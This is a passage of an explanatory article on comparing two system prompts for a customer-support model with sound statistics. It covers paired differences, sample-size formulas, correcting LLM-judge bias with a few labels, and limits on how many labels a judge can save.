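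Both prompts then answer the same messages. These should be a random sample from real use that played no part in writing the prompts.

The task model should answer each message several times, because a single reply may be lucky. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide that also covers competing prompts, separates two sources of noise. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

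(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

Here x is the model's expected score on a question, and σ² is the variance of its score across repeated answers to it. Extra answers shrink only the second term. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

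Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness. Doing so changes the behavior being tested, and it can turn noise that extra answers would reduce into noise that only extra questions can reduce.

The owner first averages the five replies to each message, because they are not independent results. Messages can also come in groups, such as three from one customer about the same parcel. Miller found that allowing for grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

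The next step is to subtract B's score from A's on each message. If d is that difference, the standard error of its average is

√(Var(d)/n)

Suppose the owner collects one reply per prompt for each of the 200 messages. A is right on 66% and B on 69%. A alone is right on 18 messages and B alone on 24, while both are right or both are wrong on the other 158. B leads by 3 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 9. If A and B were equally likely to be the one that is right on each of the 42 messages where they differ, a split of 24–18 or wider, in either direction, would occur 44% of the time.

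Treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would raise the standard error to 4.7 points. Pairing helps because some messages are hard for both prompts and others are easy for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 coding problems must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance threshold without pairing. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and so does averaging over many answers. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Wang expects larger reductions when the two systems are similar, as two prompts for one task model often are.

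Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × Var(d)/δ²

δ is the smallest gap worth detecting. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If exactly one of the two prompts is right on 21% of messages, as in the sample, the owner needs about 650 labelled messages to detect a five-point gap and about 4,100 to detect a two-point gap. Without pairing, detecting the five-point gap would take about 1,370.

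If the goal is an effect on customers, such as solving the problem without a second message, the support desk's answers cannot show which prompt is better. The owner has to assign incoming customers to A or B at random and compare how often each prompt solves the problem. Each customer gets replies from only one prompt, so the owner cannot pair the results, and telling solution rates of 65% and 70% apart takes about 1,370 customers per prompt. The test on past messages should still come first, because it can catch a prompt whose replies promise refunds the shop does not owe before any customer relies on them.

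### Correcting the judge's scores

Labels are expensive and judge calls are cheap. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, combines a few labels with many judge scores. For each prompt, the estimate of V(p) is

(judge's mean score on N unlabelled messages) + (mean of true score − judge score on n labelled messages)

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates and removes the bias. If the judge overrates a prompt by 10 points on average, the first term is 10 points too high and the second averages −10. This works only if the labelled messages are a random sample of the same kind of messages. The owner also needs a separate correction for each prompt, because the judge may overrate one more than another.

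Suppose the owner runs both prompts on another 2,000 messages and has the judge mark every reply as right or wrong.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on 2,000 unlabelled messages | 78% | 74% |
| Judge's pass rate on 200 labelled messages | 79% | 73% |
| True accuracy on the same 200 messages | 66% | 69% |
| Correction | −13 points | −4 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 65% | 70% |

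The judge alone puts A four points ahead. After the correction, B is five points ahead.

That lead is still uncertain. The judge's error on a message, meaning the true score minus the judge's score, is 0 if the judge is right and 1 or −1 if it is wrong. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 for each prompt, and that the errors on A's and B's replies are independent. Each correction then has a standard error of 0.4/√200, or 2.8 points, and the difference between the two corrections has a standard error of 4.0 points. Chance variation in the 2,000 unlabelled messages raises the standard error of B's lead to 4.2 points, so the interval for the lead runs from about −3 to 13 points.

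The same labels are fairly good evidence that the judge favors A. It overrates A by 9 points more than it overrates B, with an interval from about 1 to 17 points. The owner has reason to distrust the judge's ranking, but can't yet be confident that the opposite ranking is right.

If the judge marks so many messages that the first term adds almost no noise, a five-point lead passes the 5% threshold at about

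2 × 0.4² × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 490

labelled messages. With only 2,000 unlabelled messages, it takes about 680. An owner who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gap needs about 1,000 labels even with unlimited judge calls.

That is more than the 650 labels needed without a judge, because the judge's independent errors on the two prompts add more noise than its scores remove. In practice, the errors may partly cancel, for instance when the judge misreads the returns policy and marks both replies wrongly. If the errors on the two replies had a correlation of 0.5, about 500 labels would be enough.

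### Giving the judge the right weight

The owner can avoid making the comparison worse by giving the judge's scores less weight. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, do this for machine translation systems. Let D be the true difference between two systems on an item and F the difference in the judge's scores. Their estimate of the true gap is

λ × (mean of F on unlabelled items) + (mean of D − λF on labelled items)

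The formula does not use the judge when λ = 0, and it gives the correction used above when λ = 1. In the shop's example, F averages +4 points on the unlabelled messages and +6 on the labelled ones, while D averages −3. B's estimated lead is therefore 3 + 2λ points, which ranges from 3 to 5 depending on how much the owner relies on the judge.

When there are far more unlabelled items than labelled ones, the best weight is Cov(D, F)/Var(F), which the owner can estimate from the labelled sample. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from labels alone. The share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between D and F, so a correlation of 0.3 saves 9% and one of 0.6 saves 36%. A judge's ability to tell easy messages from hard ones doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because it affects both prompts' scores equally. A judge that tends to prefer the worse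 reply can reduce that number, because the formula gives it a negative weight.

The estimate works with any prediction, including one made without seeing replies. But a judge that reads only the prompts gives one verdict for the pair, so F is the same for every message and saves no labels. The owner could instead show the judge each message and ask which prompt will do better on it. The number of labels saved would then depend on how well those predictions matched real results.

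To check how often a judge that reads only prompts is right, the owner needs pairs of prompts whose real ranking is known. Each pair counts as one case, and about 47 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 70% of the time from one that guesses at random.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects scores in another way, using the rates at which the judge passes correct and incorrect replies. The simplest formula of this kind comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978). If the judge passes a share t of correct replies, a share f of wrong ones and a share r of all replies, the true accuracy is

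(r − f)/(t − f)

Suppose that in the labelled sample, the judge passed 127 of A's 132 correct replies and 31 of A's 68 wrong ones. For B, it passed 126 of 138 correct replies and 20 of 62 wrong ones. The corrected accuracies are then 64% for A and 71% for B, compared with 65% and 70% from the first method. With so few labels, a difference of this size between the two methods is not surprising.

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues) ranks more than two candidates by combining a few human comparisons with many from a judge. It gives each model a range of possible ranks, such as "first or second". Some ranges were wrong when they were based only on the judge's comparisons. Adding the human comparisons corrected the errors but widened the ranges. The combined ranges were still narrower and more accurate than those from the few human comparisons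 alone.

Most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items get labels, which is false when an owner keeps labelling only the closest contests. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where which pair comes next depends on earlier results.

### A limit on what a judge can save

A weak judge can reverse the ranking of strong systems, which is worse than adding noise to it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions where the judge's answers serve as the answer key. Suppose several systems are right wherever the judge is right, and also right on some questions that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra right answers is marked as a mistake, so more accurate systems get lower scores.

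Labels can correct this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that even unlimited judge verdicts can at most halve the number of labels needed. The theorem assumes that true scores and verdicts are binary (right or wrong), that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the correction method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts agree with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right.

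The proof first shows that no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's verdicts. The quantity 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in true scores that the verdicts leave unexplained. The rest of the argument shows that this share is at least a half:

1. If the system is right on a share b of items, its true scores have variance b(1 − b).
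2. Each verdict can be turned into a probability r that the reply is correct. The average squared error of this prediction is r(1 − r).
3. Someone who guessed "right" with probability r would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so the squared error is half the error rate of such guesses.
4. A judge that agrees with the true scores no more often than the system is right leaves that error rate at 1 − b or higher. The squared error is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
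5. Dividing by the variance in step 1 gives an unexplained share of at least 1/(2b), which is never below a half.

So a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2b. If a prompt is right 70% of the time and the judge agrees with the truth at most 70% of the time, the limit is 1.4, which reduces the number of labels needed by at most 29%.

High agreement can also be misleading. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its replies at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its pass rate matches the system's accuracy. But its verdicts contain no information about which replies are right, so using it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

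A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system can save more labels. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. Based on the counts above, the shop's judge assesses 82% of A's replies and 84% of B's correctly, so the limit of two does not apply. But the squared correlations are only 0.35 and 0.38, so the judge would save little more than a third of the labels needed to estimate each prompt's accuracy.

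Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2024 and earlier. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the overall saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When Llama-3.1-405B gave probabilities instead, the overall saving was also slightly more than half for Llama-3-70B. The saving also exceeded half on a few individual MMLU subjects when stronger models judged GPT-4. Dorner and colleagues suggest that larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that has the returns policy may be far better at spotting a wrong deadline than the task model is at avoiding one.

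The theorem concerns the score of a single system, not the gap between two prompts. When the judge makes the same mistakes on both replies, they can partly cancel in the gap, so for the shop the correlation between D and F is a better guide to possible savings than the limit of two.

### Rankings that change even with correct answers

Ground truth removes the judge's errors, but the ranking can still depend on which questions the owner tests. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems). Three small open models answered random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions, five of each size. Each sample used the same questions for every prompt, and the models ran without randomness, so differences in the rankings between samples came only from the questions.

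Rankings from different samples were often similar overall, but the top prompt often changed. With 200 MMLU questions, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.862 for Qwen2.5-7B, yet two samples had the same top prompt only one time in ten. For Mistral-7B the correlation was 0.595, and each of the five samples had a different top prompt. The clearly bad prompts consistently ranked low. Most of the changes were among prompts with similar average scores, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

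Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which rewards a high average and penalizes variation:

mean − z × σ/√m

Here m is the number of samples, σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores across them, and z sets the size of the penalty. They used z = 1. Suppose that over four samples, prompt A averages 71% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and prompt B averages 69.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A's bound is 67% and B's is 68.5%, so the rule picks B.

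To test the rule, they chose a prompt using four samples and scored it on the fifth. Across 18 combinations of model, test and sample size, the rule did better than picking the highest average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. Its largest gain was for Qwen on samples of 50 maths problems, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. But the standard deviation across held-out samples there was about 13 points, so this is weak evidence that the rule helps.

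The rule also penalizes variation that doesn't matter for the choice. An easy sample raises every prompt's score and a hard one lowers them all, which increases σ without changing which prompt is better. Comparing the two leading prompts' scores message by message removes this shared variation. If the paired difference is too small to distinguish from chance, the owner can label more messages or take the cheaper prompt.

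### Several judges and no labels

An owner without labels might hope that several judges can correct one another. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to do this. The probability that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j is

σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

where σ is now the logistic function, s is a candidate's score and γ_k is how sharply the judge responds to differences in score. A program estimates all the scores and all the γ values together. A judge whose verdicts look random compared with the emerging ranking gets a γ near zero and has little influence.

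This matched human preferences better than weighting every judge equally, especially when the pool mixed good judges with noisy ones. In simulations of such mixed pools, equal weighting also produced confidence intervals that narrowed as comparisons accumulated but increasingly missed the true scores.

The method can find a judge that is noisier than the rest, but it can't detect an error that all the judges share. Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that γ should be read as a judge's fit to the learned ranking, "not as a measure of objective correctness". If every judge prefers long replies, the program can't separate that preference from quality, just as it couldn't with a single judge, so it builds the preference into the scores. Adding more such judges or more comparisons only reduces the estimated uncertainty in those scores. If four of five judges share the preference, the program will probably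 give the fifth less weight, even though that judge is the most accurate.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't rule this out. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite both reversed the order of the same two systems.

A few labels can help decide whether to correct a judge for a suspected bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu and colleagues apply a correction for length only if it improves agreement with a small set of trusted items. With at least ten such items, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 decisions, although their data can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

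The shop's 200 labelled messages can reveal an error that all the judges share, because the support desk's answers don't depend on the judges. That advantage disappears if the support desk uses the same models to write its answers.
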